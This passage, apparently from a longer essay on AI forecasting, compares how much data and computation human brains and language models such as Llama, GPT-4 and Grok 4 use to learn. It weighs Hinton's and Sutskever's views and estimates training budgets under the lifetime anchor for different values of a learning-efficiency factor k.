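A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. At the same pace, a 32-year-old would have heard about 270 million, or roughly 530 million tokens, since *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) counts about two tokens per word. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 30,000 times as much language. Even someone who heard speech at a normal 200 words a minute, every waking minute until age 32, would receive 4.5 billion tokens, still about 3,500 times less than Llama.

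Including the other senses changes the comparison greatly. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human senses gather about 10⁹ bits per second, or about 7 × 10¹⁷ bits over the waking hours of 32 years. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 17 bits, and its training text contains less than 3 × 10¹⁴ bits. On this measure, a person receives about 2,500 times as much data as the model.

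Most of that sensory data is redundant, since one moment usually looks much like the next. Byrnes adds that people born blind, and even people who are deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as anyone else. Human intelligence therefore can't depend on huge amounts of visual data, although touch and action still give a blind person experiences that a language model lacks.

Because people hear so little language, the brain performs far more computation per word than a model does in training. By the figures above, a brain performs about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for every word it hears, nearly 800 times the figure of about 5 × 10¹² for Llama's training, although some of the brain's computation goes to seeing, moving and keeping the body alive. A developer with plenty of text but limited computation has good reason to process each word quickly. An animal cannot do that, because it has only its own experiences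 to learn from. These circumstances may partly explain why people need less data to learn than models do.

Brains and language models also learn different things. Language models mainly learn to predict the next token in text that people have written, much of which explains things clearly or records the results of other people's work. A child has to learn to see, walk, talk and get along with others. Dividing the totals could isolate the effect of the learning rule only if both learners had the same data, objectives and number of connections, and ended up with the same abilities.

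### Hinton's conjecture

Hinton spent decades looking for ways the brain might approximate backpropagation, but in 2023 he began to argue that backpropagation might be the better algorithm. Fortune (2023) reported him saying that large language models had 500 billion to a trillion connections and the brain had 100 trillion, yet the models knew hundreds of times more than a person. In an interview with CBS News that October, he said this suggested that a chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

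Storing so much in so few weights is impressive because facts that share weights can overwrite one another. Backpropagation makes small adjustments across the whole network, while a weaker learning rule might need many more connections to store the same amount.

But people may know less because they encounter fewer words. According to MIT Sloan's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton put the difference in knowledge at a factor of a thousand. Llama was trained on about 30,000 times as many words as a person hears. If a model like this holds a thousand times as much knowledge, it has learned much less from each word. Hinton also pointed out that AI models can process far more data than a person, and compared them to a doctor who had seen 100 million patients.

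People also have far more storage than they could fill with facts. Olin-Ammentorp uses an estimate that each synapse can store about 4.7 bits, so 10¹⁴ synapses could hold 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits. Speech conveys roughly ten bits per second. Someone who listened to speech every waking moment until age 32 and remembered all of it would have stored about 7 × 10⁹ bits, or about 1/70,000 of the brain's capacity. With so many synapses and so little experience, people would have little factual knowledge per synapse even if the brain had an excellent learning rule.

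Having many synapses may also help the brain learn. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggested to Carlsmith that the brain might have so many neurons and synapses because they make it more likely to find a solution while learning. If so, dividing a person's knowledge by the number of connections counts those connections against the brain, even though they help it learn from few examples.

Hinton's figures give a rough value for *k*, the brain's learning per operation divided by the machine's. If GPT-4 knows a thousand times as much as a person and took 21 times as much computation, it gained about 48 times as much knowledge per operation, so *k* is about 0.02. But not all of the brain's 10²⁴ FLOP went to learning facts. If only 1% did, GPT-4 used 2,100 times as much computation for a thousand times the knowledge, and *k* is about 2. Hinton's argument therefore cannot establish which learner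 does better per operation.

### Sutskever's case for human learning

Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's and a co-founder of OpenAI, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A teenager, for instance, can learn to drive in about ten hours, usually without anyone scoring every manoeuvre.

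Sutskever acknowledged that evolution might explain part of this, because human ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to improve their vision and movement. But he thought it was much less likely to explain how people learn mathematics or programming. He argued that if people learn these reliably and from few examples, they may have "just better machine learning, period".

Making models as large as brains would probably not close the gap by itself. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula for how a language model's error falls with its number of weights *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

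$$\text{error} = E_0 + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}$$

where $E_0$, *A* and *B* are constants. When a developer divides a fixed amount of computation between size and data as well as possible, the second term is 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times as large as the third. An infinitely large network would remove the second term. The third could then grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the total error, and the network would need

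$$1.82^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

times less data. People hear tens of thousands of times fewer words than a large model reads, so size can explain only a small part of the difference if this formula continues to hold. It describes one way of training, however, and a different method could use data much more efficiently.

The example of the teenage driver is weaker than it seems because a 16-year-old already has 16 years of practice at seeing, predicting how things move and controlling a body, while a network with random starting weights has none. Prior knowledge also helps people with tasks that seem new. When Dubey and colleagues replaced the familiar objects in a simple video game with meaningless patterns, people took many times longer to finish it. Tsividis and colleagues found in 2021 that a program could learn Atari-style games about as quickly as people if it started with concepts such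 as objects, physics and goals. The program did not use deep learning, but its performance showed that good starting knowledge can make learning very data-efficient.

This objection is less convincing for mathematics and programming, which is why Sutskever emphasised them. But a student of programming already knows a language, understands goals and can ask a teacher about a specific mistake. A fair comparison would give a model similar preparation and the same chance to ask questions.

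A learner can also learn more from each example by doing more computation on it. EfficientZero, a 2021 program, matched typical human scores on Atari games after only two hours of play. It learned a model of each game and used it to predict the results of possible moves, which took extra computation. If people do something similar when they think ahead or replay memories, they may learn more from each experience without learning more from each operation.

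Sutskever raised another possibility, that neurons may perform more computation than researchers think. Carlsmith describes an extreme version. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a seven-layer network to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed model of a single cortical neuron, and running this network takes about 10⁷ FLOP per simulated millisecond. For 10¹¹ neurons, that would be 10²¹ FLOP per second, or 10³⁰ over 10⁹ seconds of growing up. People might then generalise better than trained models because their brains do far more computation. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain requires this much, and a smaller network might reproduce the neuron equally well. He also points out that a system that takes a lot of computation to predict, such as a hurricane, doesn't necessarily perform that much useful computation itself.

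### Objectives, algorithms and hardware

People may also learn well because of what their brains optimize. *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, which Marblestone wrote with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording, proposes that the brain has many objectives, which differ between areas and change during development. For example, an infant might first learn to look at faces, which would give it better data for learning about people later. A brain with such objectives could learn efficiently even if each synapse followed a fairly ordinary gradient.

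Language models provide some evidence that the objective affects how much a system learns per operation. Sutskever remarked that reinforcement learning on long tasks uses a lot of computation for relatively little learning, because the model may have to produce a long answer before it gets feedback on whether the answer was right. Predicting text gives it feedback on every token. Both kinds of training use backpropagation, so learning per operation can change greatly when only the objective changes.

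The main difficulty with Marblestone's proposal is that researchers have not identified most of the brain's objectives or measured how much they help. Models trained to predict text have also gained many abilities that nobody designed a separate objective for. Some kinds of intelligence may therefore not need a long list of inborn objectives, even if such a list explains how children learn so quickly.

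Byrnes expects the biggest improvement to come from a different algorithm. Besides the reasons for a low *k* described in the first section, he points to abilities that no current algorithm seems to have, even with the same experience as a person. For example, he argues that no known general learning algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. He has guessed that one consumer gaming chip might be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch and to run it.

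That guess requires a very low *k*. A gaming chip such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 performs at most about 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, by Matuschak's figures, so it would take about 380 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. For training to finish in ten years, *k* would have to be about 0.03, and for it to finish in one year, about 0.003. These values are possible if the brain's algorithm is good and its neurons are a wasteful way of carrying it out, but no one has built a system that learns this efficiently.

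Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain's synapses can store between 59 and 590 terabytes, far more than the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory, but much of the brain's capacity may be redundant. By the calculation above, a lifetime of continuous speech would fit into one gigabyte. Computation is a better reason for doubt than memory. The methods that seem most likely to give machines human-like data efficiency, such as imagining outcomes and replaying experience, tend to use more computation per example. Byrnes's unknown algorithm would have to achieve the same efficiency without that extra computation.

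In a 2022 essay on brain efficiency, the engineer Jake Cannell argued that the brain's hardware is close to the physical limits for a conventional computer, especially in energy use. If evolution did so well with the hardware, one might expect it to have found a very good learning algorithm too.

Olin-Ammentorp's figures partly support the claim about energy. At an average of 0.7 spikes per second and 20 watts, the brain performs between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey he cites fall below the lower figure, though some that use very low-precision numbers approach or exceed it. He also estimates that a person's whole body uses about as much energy in 25 years as it takes to train a model with 10 billion weights. But when a chip processes many requests together, a language model can use less energy per word than the 6 joules a person's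 brain uses per word in conversation.

These figures do not determine *k*, because using less energy per operation does not change how much a learner gains from each one. Efficient hardware also does not imply an efficient algorithm. Evolution could improve the brain's hardware gradually, since a small energy saving helps an animal every day, but a better way of sending errors through many layers might require several coordinated changes to the wiring before it helped at all.

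### What different values of *k* would mean

The table shows the training budget that the raw lifetime anchor gives for three values of *k*.

| *k* | What it means | Training budget (FLOP) | First model in the earlier table to exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Machines learn 100 times as much per operation | 10²² | GPT-3 (2020) |
| 1 | Brains and machines learn equally well per operation | 10²⁴ | GPT-4 (2023) |
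| 100 | Brains learn 100 times as much per operation | 10²⁶ | Grok 4 (2025) |

These budgets differ by a factor of 10,000, but training runs passed all three within about five years. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training computation grew about 1,600-fold, or 4.4-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold difference in *k* changes the date when training runs reach the budget by only about three years. Even Cotra's preferred *k* of 1,000 gives a budget of 10²⁷ FLOP, only twice Grok 4's total.

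When they appeared, none of these models had an effect comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. If 10²⁴ FLOP is right for the brain, and if as much learning as an adult has done is all a machine needs to have such an effect, then *k* must have been above 500 for the methods used to train Grok 4. Those methods would then have obtained less than 1/500 as much of the relevant learning from each operation as a brain does.

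Both conditions are doubtful. If the brain's total is 10²⁶ FLOP, the same reasoning shows only that *k* is above 5, and if it is 10³⁰, Grok 4 used far less computation than a person. The models may also have learned a lot, but not the right things. A model trained mostly to predict text could know far more than any adult and still lack practice at managing a long project. Different data or objectives would then help more than additional computation for the same training. The effects of a sufficiently capable model could also take years to appear, as people find uses for it and reorganise their work.

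Now that training runs have passed these budgets, developers would not have to wait for cheaper chips if someone found a much better algorithm. In 2020, a method with a *k* of 1 would have needed about three times as much computation as GPT-3. It would now need about 1/500 as much as Grok 4. Matuschak lists a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for Nvidia's H100 chip, so 10,000 of them could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours at full speed, or in about three days at a more realistic 40% of that speed. The machine would also need suitable experience to learn from, and some parts of the training might have to happen one after another.

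For the same reason, the lifetime anchor can no longer give a future date for any of the three values of *k*. A forecaster who thinks one of these values is right has to explain what else was missing when training runs passed the budget it implies, and estimate how long it will take to supply what was missing.
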